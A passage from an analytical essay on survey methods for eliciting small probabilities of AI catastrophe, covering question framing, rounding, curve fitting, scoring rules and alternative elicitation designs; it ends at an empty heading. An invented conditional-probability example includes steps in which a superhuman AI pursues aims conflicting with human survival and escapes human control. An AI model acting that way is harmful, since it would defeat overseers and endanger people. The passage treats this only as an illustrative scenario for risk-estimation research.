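People who round to the nearest 5% could answer 5% when they believe 3%. A more radical objection is that people who write 5% may mean something like 0.01% or 0.000001%, because they have little practice with probabilities and use 5% to mean "very unlikely". The main reason to take this objection seriously is the XPT follow-up, in which the public's answers fell almost a millionfold. AI Impacts concluded in its October 2025 FAQ that this is unlikely to be a big problem for ESPAI.

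Part of the reply is that someone rounding a tiny probability to a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good argument against the idea that people are rounding to whole numbers, but a weaker one against the idea that they never had a number in mind and chose 5% because it sounded suitably low. The students who judged psychiatric patients seem to have chosen answers this way, based on where the answers fell on the scale.

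AI Impacts also argues that the higher answers would be hard to explain if 5% meant less than 1%. By the same logic, 10% might mean less than 2%, and it is unclear what 50% would mean. Many respondents gave these higher numbers, and it would be strange if they were all confused attempts to express a tiny probability. It would also be strange if many respondents really believed the probability was above 10% but very few believed it was around 5%.

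This argument is strong, and the quartiles show how much it could lower the median. Suppose every answer from 5% to just under 10% on the general question in 2023 really meant a chance close to zero, while all other answers were sincere. If those answers made up no more than a quarter of the total, the true median could not be below the lower quartile, which was about 1%. (On the five-outcome question, answers in that range made up a fifth.) That is much lower than 5%, but still 300,000 times the 1 in 30 million from the XPT follow-up.

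AI Impacts weakens its case by conceding that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. This would leave the median unchanged only if the people who answered 5% really meant 5%. Fewer than half of respondents to the general question gave 10% or more in 2023, so if answers of 1% and 5% both stood for tiny chances, more than half of respondents, including the median respondent, would believe the risk was tiny.

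In the December 2024 round, 51% of respondents across the three versions of the question answered 10% or more. Even if every smaller answer stood for a chance of practically zero, the combined median would remain 10%. To argue for a lower median, a critic would now have to claim that some answers of 10% also stand for tiny chances, which is harder to believe. But 51% is only one percentage point above half, and the share among all the researchers invited could easily be slightly below half.

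The mean hardly depends on this dispute. Replacing every answer below 10% with zero would lower the 2023 mean on the general question from 16.2% to no less than about 12.8%, because small answers contribute little to it. Critics who want to dismiss the mean need to question the answers of 50% and above.

AI Impacts calls the effect in the XPT follow-up extreme and surprising, and says it knows of only one observation of it. It also doubts that people would stick to the lower numbers. If they did, those who thought more about AI risk would presumably come across other rare events, compare them with AI, and drastically reduce their estimates. But the researchers who have thought most about how advanced AI would affect society give probabilities as high as everyone else's, or somewhat higher.

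This comparison is less convincing because the two groups differ in more than how much they have thought about the risk. People who decide that the risk is negligible may lose interest, so those who have thought about it a great deal may be the more worried ones. People who read about AI risk also see other people's percentages more often than they see the chance of death by lightning. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or show some of them examples of rare events.

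Elsewhere in the FAQ, AI Impacts reports that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the subject had a median answer of 5%, the same as the whole group. AI Impacts uses this result to show that the median was not produced by worried researchers answering the survey in greater numbers. It is good evidence for that, but it doesn't support the claim that 5% is a considered estimate. People who cannot remember thinking about a subject have to produce a number on the spot, and if their number matches everyone else's, 5% may just be the usual way to say that something is unlikely but possible.

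People can also repeat a number without working it out themselves. When Kauk put ESPAI's general question to language models and told them to use as many decimal places as they needed, their median answer was 10.0%. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks it plausible that the models repeat an average of what people have written. AI researchers who have seen earlier survey results could likewise repeat those numbers.

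AI Impacts points out that several wordings of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%. This makes it unlikely that the result depends on one odd phrase, or on whether the question mentions 100 years. However, all the versions ask for a percentage. If that format leads people to write 5% when they mean "very unlikely", it would do so in every version, and the answers would be consistent but too high.

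AI Impacts already tests its survey by having people say aloud what the questions mean to them as they take it. The same interviews could show what people mean by 5%. An interviewer could ask someone who gives that answer whether they would be surprised if the event happened in one of 20 similar worlds. A reply that the event is much rarer than that would support the objection, although the interviewer's question could itself suggest a lower answer.

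### Smaller probabilities in LEAP

LEAP's experts gave some much smaller answers when researchers specified a near date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's survey of May and June 2026, in which experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

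| Catastrophe by | Median if progress is slow | Median if progress is rapid | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Five of the six medians are common round numbers. The exception is 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250, so at least half of these experts gave answers well below 1% rather than treating 1% or 5% as the lowest answer they could give for a possible event.

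The LEAP medians for 2100 lie on either side of the 5% that ESPAI respondents gave for the next 100 years, but the two surveys cover different events. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity counts in LEAP even if everyone else survives, while a permanent loss of human power without mass deaths counts only in ESPAI. The LEAP experts also had to assume a particular speed of progress. The similar numbers are therefore weak evidence that the two groups agree.

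The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes the difference between the scenarios as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits the medians for 2050 and 2100, but not the one for 2030. Rounding also makes the fivefold figure uncertain. If experts who answered 1% were rounding to the nearest 1%, and those who answered 5% to the nearest 5%, the unrounded medians for 2050 could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5% in one scenario and from 2.5% to 7.5% in the other, so the increase could be less than twofold or as much as fifteenfold.

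The same problem affects estimates of AI's share of the total danger. The institute divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by that expert's probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median ratio was about 67% for rapid progress and 30% for slow progress. An expert who wrote 10% for AI and 15% for all causes would have a ratio of 67%. But if both answers were rounded to the nearest 5%, the ratio of the underlying beliefs could be anywhere from 43% to 100%.

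Comparing the answers for the three dates also gives a rough check on whether experts used the larger numbers just to mean "unlikely". Under rapid progress, a 1% chance by the end of 2030 is a risk of about 0.22% a year. At that rate, the chance would be about 5% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, compared with medians of 5% and 10%. Under slow progress, the 2030 median implies about 0.4% by 2050 and 1.3% by 2100, compared with medians of 1% and 2%. The medians for the later dates are within a factor of about two and a half of those implied by the 2030 medians. If experts answered 10% for 2100 but believed the chance was 1 in a million, the 1% for 2030 would have to be too high by a similar factor. This could happen if experts chose a number for one date by feel and scaled the others to match it.

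## Fixed years against fixed probabilities in surveys of AI experts

AI researchers predict earlier dates when a survey gives them a probability and asks for the year than when it gives them a year and asks for the probability. This is the best replicated effect of question format in surveys about AI, and ESPAI found it in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The experiments concern the timing of technical milestones, not catastrophe, but they may still be relevant because a question about "the probability of extinction by 2100" also names a year and asks for a probability.

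### The experiment

ESPAI randomly assigns half of its respondents to each framing for the whole survey. For most milestones, the fixed-years group gives the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the fixed-probabilities group gives the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

For human-level AI (ESPAI's "high-level machine intelligence"), the longest period is 40 years instead of 50. The 40 was a typing error in 2016, and the team kept it so that later rounds would be comparable. In the survey form from AI Impacts (2022), both groups are told to assume for this question that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

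The team first tested the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that these workers, like the experts, gave later forecasts in the fixed-years framing. It gives no figures for them, so we cannot tell whether expertise made the effect smaller.

### Results for each framing

The table shows median answers from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and from Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* One group of respondents gave the answers in the three columns of years, and the other gave those in the three columns of percentages.

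| Milestone | Years to 10% chance | Years to 50% chance | Years to 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver, 2016 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson, 2016 | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon, 2016 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher, 2016 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
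| Human-level AI, 2016 | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (40 years) |
| Human-level AI, 2023 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| All occupations, 2023 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% |

In a 2016 survey, researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI answered 40 years, while those asked how likely it was within 40 years answered 30%. The two groups also differed on when there would be a 50% chance that surgeons' work could be automated, with one answering 30 years and the other 50.

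AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says the 2022 survey repeated the experiment with authors from the same two conferences and almost identical questions. Grace's *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports the results for human-level AI, with each group's answers combined into a curve. The fixed-probabilities group reached a 50% chance after 29 years and the fixed-years group after 46. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found corresponding figures of 17 and 34 years.

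The gap between the framings was therefore 17 years in both rounds, more than the 13 years by which the headline date for human-level AI moved between rounds. The forecasts from each framing fell by the same 12 years, so a reader can compare answers within one framing to see whether researchers' expectations have changed, even without knowing which framing gives the better dates.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the 2016 sample was small. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* includes a regression that accounts for each person's region, seniority, citations and gender. It implies that the fixed-probabilities framing brought a person's date for human-level AI about 29% closer, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 49%. Region had a larger effect, with people who had studied in North America giving dates nearly three times as far away as people who had studied in Asia.

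### Where the framings differ most

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. The median answers for these tasks show whether the gap between the two framings is the same at every probability.

For 15 of these tasks, the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance at 10 years. If framing made no difference, the fixed-years group should have given these tasks a 50% chance within 10 years. Its median was below 50% for seven tasks, 50% for five and above 50% for three. The 15 medians averaged 42%, so the two framings produced only slightly different answers.

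The two groups disagreed much more at high probabilities. For six other tasks, including folding laundry and telephone banking, the fixed-probabilities group expected the chance to reach 90% after 10 years, while the fixed-years group put it at only 40% to 70%. Both groups gave truck driving a 50% chance of being automated after 10 years, but for 20 years the fixed-probabilities group gave 90% and the fixed-years group gave 75%.

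Only three tasks allow a similar comparison at 10%, and the results were mixed. The fixed-probabilities group's median answer was that each task would have a 10% chance after 10 years. The fixed-years group's medians were 20% for translating a newly discovered language, 5% for proving publishable theorems and 1% for writing a bestseller. A few dozen people answered about each task, split about evenly between the two framings, so individual medians are unreliable. Still, the effect seems less consistent at low probabilities, which matter for most estimates of AI catastrophe.

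### From three answers to a curve

Someone who gives probabilities for three dates has not given any for the years in between. To combine these answers with those of people who named years instead, the ESPAI team turns each person's three answers into a curve that covers every future year.

The team uses the gamma distribution, which gives the chance that the milestone will arrive within *t* years as

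F(t) = [1/(Γ(k)θᵏ)] × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹e^(−x/θ) dx

Here *k* sets the curve's shape, θ (theta) stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. To fit the curve to the person's three answers, a computer looks for the values of *k* and θ that give the smallest sum of squared differences between the person's probability and the curve's at each point.

Suppose someone expects a 10% chance of human-level AI after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50, which were the 2023 medians. A curve with *k* = 1.5 and θ = 17 gives 10%, 50% and 88%. The last figure is slightly off because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot pass through every set of three points. The curve also implies a 24% chance within 10 years, which the person never stated.

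The team then averages everyone's probabilities for each future year, giving the two framings equal weight. The headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%. In the 2023 survey, that year was 2047. By then, the fixed-probabilities group's curve was already above 50% and the fixed-years group's was still below it by the same amount, so neither framing alone produced that date.

Averaging the years would give absurd results, because the survey team records "never" as 100,000,000 years. In the 2023 data, the mean number of years until a 90% chance of automating all occupations was about a million, while the median was 100. A mean that high is what we would expect if one person in a hundred wrote "never".

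### What the choice of curve and average changes

Adamczewski tested how much these choices affect the 2023 results. The gamma curve can badly misrepresent an individual's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance after 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This can happen because the curve is fitted by minimizing squared gaps, which gives a five-point gap the same weight everywhere, although moving from 94% to 99% changes the odds much more than moving from 50% to 55%.

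When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three answers, the combined forecast barely changed. The choice of curve cannot have created the framing effect, since the effect already appears in the medians of the original answers.

The method of averaging matters much more. When Adamczewski took the median probability for each year instead of the mean, the forecast reached low probabilities later and high probabilities earlier. The reanalysis also merged the questions about all tasks and all occupations, though that difference in wording by itself moves dates by decades. With both changes, the forecast reached 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103, compared with 2031 and 2110 in the original analysis of human-level AI. Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the median was an improvement.

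Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more influence to very small probabilities. For two people, it multiplies their odds together, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability. Adamczewski compares it with the ordinary mean:

| Two answers | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

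The ordinary mean hardly changes when one person's estimate becomes ten times smaller. The geometric mean falls by about two thirds, but a single answer of 0% can make it 0%. Many ESPAI respondents do give 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski could use the geometric mean only after replacing extreme answers with less extreme ones. Raising all answers below about 10% to 10% and lowering all those above about 90% to 90% gave results close to the ordinary mean. Readers can therefore learn very little from an average ESPAI curve about whether the researchers with the lowest estimates believe 1% or 1 in a million.

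### Which framing is more accurate

Grace and colleagues say they do not know which framing is more accurate, and AI Impacts says the same in its account of the effect. Weighting the two equally is a compromise, and the data provide no evidence that the truth lies halfway between them.

There is also some disagreement about whether the effect exists outside surveys about AI. AI Impacts writes that it has not seen the bias elsewhere. But *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports the same 2016 survey, cites work by Tidwell, Wallsten and colleagues as earlier evidence of differences between the two framings. The paper does not say whether people in those studies also gave later dates when the question fixed the years. If the studies found some other difference, both statements could be true.

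The ten-year questions from the 2016 survey came due in mid-2026, so researchers can now check the answers, but even a clear result would be hard to interpret. If AI progressed faster than most researchers expected, the framing that produces earlier dates would look more accurate, whether or not it helped people express their beliefs. The same framing might do worse for a technology that progressed slowly.

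### The size of the shift at an early date

Researchers' 2023 estimates of the chance of human-level AI within 10 years illustrate what the effect could mean for smaller probabilities. The fixed-years group's median was 10%. The fixed-probabilities group did not give a probability for that date, but its medians were 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance, so its figure for 10 years must lie between 10% and 50%. A straight line between the two points gives 23%, and the gamma curve described above gives 24%.

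By this estimate, the fixed-probabilities framing more than doubles the chance. If the same factor applied to extinction, an answer of 5% would become about 12%. That difference would matter to a policymaker, but it is far smaller than the 600,000-fold difference between the percent and 1-in-X answers in the XPT's public survey.

The estimate becomes much less certain below 10%. In 2023, the fixed-years group gave a median chance of 2% that machines could do all occupations within 20 years. The fixed-probabilities group expected the chance to reach 10% after 40 years. If that chance rose in a straight line from zero, it would be 5% after 20 years, two and a half times the fixed-years answer. But a gamma curve fitted to that group's three medians rises very slowly at first and gives about 0.1% after 20 years, one-twentieth of the fixed-years answer.

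The survey cannot show which question format gives answers closer to the truth, because the fixed-probabilities group was given no questions about chances below 10%. Most estimates of AI catastrophe are below 10%, and we do not know the size or even the direction of the framing effect at those probabilities.

### Events that may never happen

Most researchers who answer questions about human-level AI seem to expect it eventually. Müller and Bostrom asked experts when the chance of it would reach 50% and 90%, and let them tick "never" instead of naming a year. Only 4.1% ticked "never" for 50%, and 16.5% did for 90%. The main question for these experts was when human-level AI would arrive, whereas with extinction the main question is whether it will happen at all.

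A simple formula separates the two:

probability by year *t* = L × F(t)

Here *L* is the chance that the event ever happens, and *F(t)* is the chance that it happens by year *t* if it happens at all. If someone considers a milestone certain, *L* is 100%, and their probability that it happens by a given year can be almost anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on when they expect it. If they give an event a 6% chance of ever happening, their probability for any year cannot exceed 6%, whatever timing they expect.

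Suppose someone accepts this 6% chance and thinks that, if extinction happens, there is an even chance it comes within 40 years. (The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant for as long as it lasts.) Suppose also that a different framing halves that estimate to 20 years, about the same proportional change as ESPAI found for human-level AI in 2023.

| Even chance of happening within, if it happens at all | Probability within 10 years | Probability within 75 years | Probability of ever happening |
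|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 1.0% | 4.4% | 6% |
| 20 years | 1.8% | 5.6% | 6% |

The probability for the next 10 years nearly doubles, while that for the next 75 years rises by only about a quarter. If the framing affects only timing, it should therefore change estimates for 2030 more than those for 2100.

Answers to ESPAI's extinction questions suggest that beliefs about timing can have little effect on the probability given for a whole century. In 2023, the mean answer was 16.2% with no time limit and 14.4% for the next 100 years. If the two questions measure the same beliefs, respondents placed almost nine tenths of the risk within the next century, and moving the rest into that period would raise the 100-year figure by less than two points. But respondents may have paid little attention to the time limit, in which case their answers don't reflect their views about timing.

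The framing could also affect *L*. Someone asked to name the year when the risk reaches a certain level may assume that it will reach that level. The milestone experiments provide little evidence about this, because so few experts doubted that human-level AI would arrive. The instruction to assume no major disruption to science further weakens the comparison, since many catastrophes would be such disruptions.

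### The untested reverse question

A direct test would be to ask experts, "By what year does the chance of human extinction from AI reach 1%?" No published survey of AI experts seems to have included this question.

The lowest threshold that ESPAI uses for milestones, 10%, would be too high for a question about extinction. Grace and colleagues found that only 47% of respondents to the general extinction question in 2023 gave a probability of 10% or more, so the median answer would probably be "never". With a threshold of 1%, about three quarters of respondents should be able to name a year.

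A survey that asked experts when the probability of extinction from AI would reach a given level would need a "never" option, and the researchers would have to include those answers in their results. Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their averages, which made human-level AI seem closer than the whole group believed. In a survey about extinction, leaving them out would remove the people least worried about AI. Researchers could keep these answers in the median by treating "never" as later than any named year.

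One result is weak evidence that the milestone effect could carry over. College graduates in the XPT predicted a year of extinction that seems to imply about twice the risk by 2100 that they gave as a percentage. This difference is in the same direction as in ESPAI. However, the year question did not specify a probability, and those respondents' other answers were badly inconsistent.

In a split-ballot version, half of the experts would estimate the chance of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The other half would name the years when the chance reaches 0.1%, 1% and 5%, or answer "never". If the first group's median for 2050 were 1%, the second group's median year for 1% should also be 2050. An earlier year would mean that the milestone effect extends to extinction.

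The percentages in the question could act as anchors, since mentioning 1% may make it seem a reasonable estimate. To check, the researchers could show some of the second group 0.001%, 0.01% and 1% instead. Everyone in that group would still give a year for 1%, and the difference between the two sets of answers for 1% would show how much the other percentages had influenced them.

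## Scored forecasts and methods for asking about very small probabilities

A question format can get accurate small probabilities from people only if they can tell such probabilities apart. Someone who answers 1% in one format and 0.1% in another may have no idea which is closer to the truth. Researchers can test this skill on forecasts of ordinary events whose outcomes they know, but not on forecasts of extinction.

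### Rounding tournament forecasts

The Good Judgment Project took part in a series of forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. Participants gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a particular date. They made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Each year, the project named the top 2% of them superforecasters.

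Researchers later rounded 888,328 of these forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions, to see how much accuracy this would lose. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal ranges and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range. With three ranges, for example, 2% and 30% both became about 17%. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better.

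| Average increase in the Brier score | Seven ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores were already close to zero. If someone gives an event a 1% chance and it does not happen, the squared error is 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven ranges, makes the error about 50 times larger, although both forecasts were good. On the median question, rounding to seven ranges raised the superforecasters' scores by 10%.

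Much of the superforecasters' loss came from the ends of the scale. When the researchers also tried the seven categories that US intelligence agencies use, which are narrower near 0% and 100%, the average loss dropped from 40% to 6%. The superforecasters were evidently right to give many events probabilities well below 7%.

Other forecasters gained much less from giving precise small probabilities. For forecasts below about 15%, seven-range rounding made the average score of superforecasters 86% worse and that of forecasters as a whole 3% worse. On the median question, it made the scores of forecasters as a whole slightly better. Some people may have been too confident that unlikely events would not happen, and rounding made their forecasts less extreme. But rounding also moved answers of 10% down to 7%, which improves the score whenever the event does not happen.

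Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist who worked on this research, noted that precise numbers improved accuracy especially for very rare events, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. However, the tournament results cannot show whether anyone can tell 1% from 0.1%. The finest scale the researchers considered was whole percentages, and they put all forecasts below about 15% in one group. About three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of 5%. The researchers estimated that the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 equal ranges, each around nine percentage points wide. Superforecasters may make finer distinctions near zero, but the tournament had too few questions to test this at 0.1%. Even if all 380 questions had been about events with that probability, we would expect fewer than one to happen.

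### Differences between individuals in the XPT

The XPT let people enter much smaller numbers, and the superforecasters' probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 spanned 11 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Most of the 29 AI experts gave probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, while two gave far lower ones. Fifteen specialists in existential risk agreed more closely, to within one or two orders of magnitude.

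The disagreement was greater for earlier dates. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude, and even the specialists in existential risk disagreed widely. The gap between the medians of AI experts and superforecasters was also widest for 2030.

| Extinction from AI by | AI experts' median | Superforecasters' median | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
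| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

Everyone answered in percent, so the unit cannot explain why one superforecaster's answer was billions of times higher than another's. They may have had different beliefs, especially about whether AI would be powerful enough to be dangerous by 2030. Or they may have shared a belief such as "almost impossible", which one expressed as 0.001% and another as 0.0000001%. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would help separate these explanations. If a person's two answers differed by a factor of 1,000 and nothing relevant had happened in between, much of the spread would be noise.

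Combining many answers can reduce noise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones on the 38 XPT questions with known outcomes. But a median cancels only errors that differ from person to person, so if a question format makes everyone's answer ten times too high, the median will also be ten times too high.

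### Why experience teaches little about rare events

Forecasters can check their small probabilities only by seeing how often the events happen. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The first expects three to happen, and the second expects 0.3.

| Events that happen | Chance if 1% is right | Chance if 0.1% is right | Forecast that the result favours |
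|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 74.1% | 0.1%, by 15 to 1 |
| One | 14.9% | 22.2% | 0.1%, by 1.5 to 1 |
| Two or more | 80.2% | 3.7% | 1%, by 22 to 1 |

Three hundred questions would usually be enough to choose between these two people, but forecasters rarely get so many suitable ones. If all 38 resolved XPT questions had been of this kind and none of the events had happened, the result would have favoured 0.1% by only 1.4 to 1. Smaller probabilities require more questions, and distinguishing 1 in a million from 1 in 10 million equally well would take about three million. The questions must also be unrelated, because ten questions about the same war provide much less information than ten about different subjects.

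A forecaster who always answers 0% to questions about rare events can look very accurate until one of the events occurs. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual XPT participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. It says the rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. One surprise does not prove that either figure was too low, since about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen. But superforecasters also gave lower probabilities than domain experts to the scores that language models achieved on three other tests. Together, these results are more useful evidence, although all four questions depended on the same general progress in AI.

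The institute found no significant relationship between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks. But among the public, more accurate forecasters tended to give lower probabilities of extinction. They may have judged the risk better or just been more comfortable with small numbers, which would help on both kinds of question.

### The Brier and logarithmic rules

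Tournaments reward forecasts according to a scoring rule. Under a "proper" scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, compare two such rules. If *f* is the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, the scores are:

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

Logarithmic score = ln(f)

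This version of the Brier score runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), twice the scale used in the rounding study. The logarithmic score runs from 0 (best) down to minus infinity.

To see how much each rule rewards accuracy about small probabilities, suppose the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*. On average, the forecaster's score is worse than that of someone who says *p* by:

Brier cost = 2(q − p)²

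Logarithmic cost = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

| True chance | Forecast | Expected Brier cost | Expected logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.9% | 0.000162 | 0.000162 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000162 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000162 | 0.0141 |

All three forecasts are wrong by 0.9 percentage points, so the Brier rule penalizes them equally. But the first error would hardly matter to anyone, while the other two make a risk seem ten times larger or smaller than it is. A forecaster who wants a good Brier score therefore has almost no reason to spend an hour deciding between 1% and 0.1%. The logarithmic rule penalizes the other two errors about 40 and 90 times as heavily as the first.

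Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithmic rule for this reason, and because it penalizes false certainty. If someone declares an event impossible and it happens, their logarithmic score is minus infinity, which no later forecast can offset. Their Brier score would be 2, which they could make up for on later questions.

The researchers who rounded the tournament forecasts chose the Brier rule partly because the logarithmic rule is so severe. About 19% of the forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, and a single wrong one would have produced an infinite penalty. To use the logarithmic rule as a check, the researchers had to change 0% to 1%, which removes any distinction below 1%. Tournament organizers could set a much lower limit, such as 1 in a billion, but they would have to tell forecasters about it, and forecasters might then treat it as a suggested answer.

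The logarithmic rule also provides no extra evidence about which forecaster is right. In the example with 300 events, the person who said 0.1% gets the better total score under both rules if at most one event happens, and the worse one if two or more do. The logarithmic rule increases the reward for thinking about small probabilities, but forecasters still have to wait to see whether rare events happen.

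Some people would change the scoring rules to penalize underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because underestimates could be more dangerous. Karger and colleagues reject this because it would encourage forecasters to report higher probabilities than they believe. They think policymakers should receive honest forecasts and then decide how cautious to be.

### Paying for forecasts of extinction

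Neither rule works normally for extinction. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to pay the forecasters or receive the money. If it doesn't, the organizers can't score a forecast for 2100 until that year is over, when many of the forecasters will have died. A forecaster who cares only about money should answer 0% whatever they believe, because they can collect only if humanity survives.

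Karger and colleagues propose "reciprocal scoring". Organizers randomly divide accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The organizers can then score the predictions within days. The idea is that if everyone on the other team is trying to work out the truth, the best way to predict their median is to do the same.

Reciprocal scoring might encourage people to work harder, but it would not correct an error that both teams share. If a percent box leads most people to write 5%, each team will score well by predicting that the other will say 5%. The XPT used reciprocal scoring, and its participants still disagreed almost as much at the end as at the beginning.

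### Asking for cut-off values

Because payment helps so little, researchers have suggested several ways to make the question easier to answer. Karger and colleagues propose giving forecasters a probability and asking what size of outcome matches it, instead of having them choose from ranges set by the researchers. For AI, a survey might ask, "How many deaths from AI by 2100 would have only a 1% chance of being exceeded?" and then repeat the question for 0.1%. If someone answers 100 million and 4 billion, their estimated chance of extinction must be below 0.1%, because 4 billion deaths would leave about half of humanity alive.

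The answers give only an upper limit on the chance of extinction, unless the survey also asks about much smaller probabilities. The method could still show whether respondents have a clear idea of extinction. A commenter on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), an announcement written with the Forecasting Research Institute, pointed out that the XPT defined extinction as a fall in the population to about 5,000 people, a loss of 99.99994%. The commenter suspected that many forecasters had a loss of 99% to 99.99% in mind, and recommended also asking about intermediate disasters.

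People find cut-off questions difficult. When researchers asked 1,147 people recruited online for five values at increasing probabilities, some gave values that fell as the probabilities rose, or that rose and then fell. The researchers took this as a sign of confusion. A survey could check the order automatically and ask respondents to correct it.

The stated probabilities can also anchor people's answers, as in a fixed-probabilities question about dates. In an experiment with 732 people, van Veldhuizen and Wengström (2024) found that anchors moved answers less when the survey asked for a whole range of possible values with their probabilities than when it asked only for an average. Cut-off questions also make people consider several possible outcomes, so they may reduce anchoring in the same way, but the experiment does not establish this for probabilities below 1%.

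### Breaking the event into steps

Another proposal from Karger and colleagues is a conditional tree, which divides a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. Respondents estimate the chance of each step, assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and the researchers multiply the answers. Here is an invented example:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| AI becomes far more capable than humans by 2100 | 50% |
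| It pursues aims that conflict with human survival | 10% |
| People fail to stop it | 10% |
| Everyone dies, rather than some surviving | 20% |
| All four steps | 0.1% |

This method avoids the problem of typing tiny percentages because respondents never have to write a number below 10%. It also shows where they disagree. Two respondents whose totals differ by a factor of 100 might agree on every step except whether humans could stop the AI.

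The errors multiply too, though. If each of the four answers is twice what it should be, the result is 16 times too high. The number of steps can also affect the total. Someone who tends to answer 70% when unsure will get 17% with five steps and 3% with ten, even if both trees describe the same event, so the researchers' choice of tree acts much like an anchor. A tree can also leave out routes to extinction, which makes the total too low.

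The commenter who asked for intermediate disasters expected trees to produce much lower estimates of extinction than direct questions, but lower estimates would not necessarily be more accurate. Karger and colleagues propose the method but report no test of its accuracy for tiny probabilities. Researchers could test it on rare events with known frequencies by giving some people a direct question, some a short tree and some a long tree.

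### Comparing the risk with known events

Morris suggests borrowing a method from research on how people judge sensations such as brightness. Respondents would say whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than a given event, such as death by lightning, without having to give a number.

A survey can turn such comparisons into an estimate by using each answer to narrow the range of possible probabilities. Suppose the range starts as 1 in 1 to 1 in a billion, which is nine orders of magnitude. The first comparison uses an event near the middle, at about 1 in 30,000. If the respondent says that extinction is less likely, the next event is near the middle of the remaining range, at about 1 in 6 million. Five comparisons reduce the range to less than a third of an order of magnitude, so its highest value is about twice its lowest.

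Asking people whether an AI catastrophe is more or less likely than each of a series of familiar events works only if they know roughly how likely those events are or the survey tells them. It can also cause anchoring, as the same kind of question did in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. Someone who starts with lightning may end up with a lower answer than someone who starts with car accidents. An early mistake is also hard to undo, because each answer rules out part of the range of probabilities.

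Researchers can at least measure how much the starting event, or anchor, affects estimates by choosing it at random. If people who start at 1 in 100 and people who start at 1 in a million reach similar estimates, the anchor has had little effect. Using several anchors may also be better than using one. Clausen and Welsh (2018) describe benefits of this approach in *Multiple anchors and the MOLE*, although it would still need to be tested on tiny probabilities.

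### Choosing an order of magnitude first

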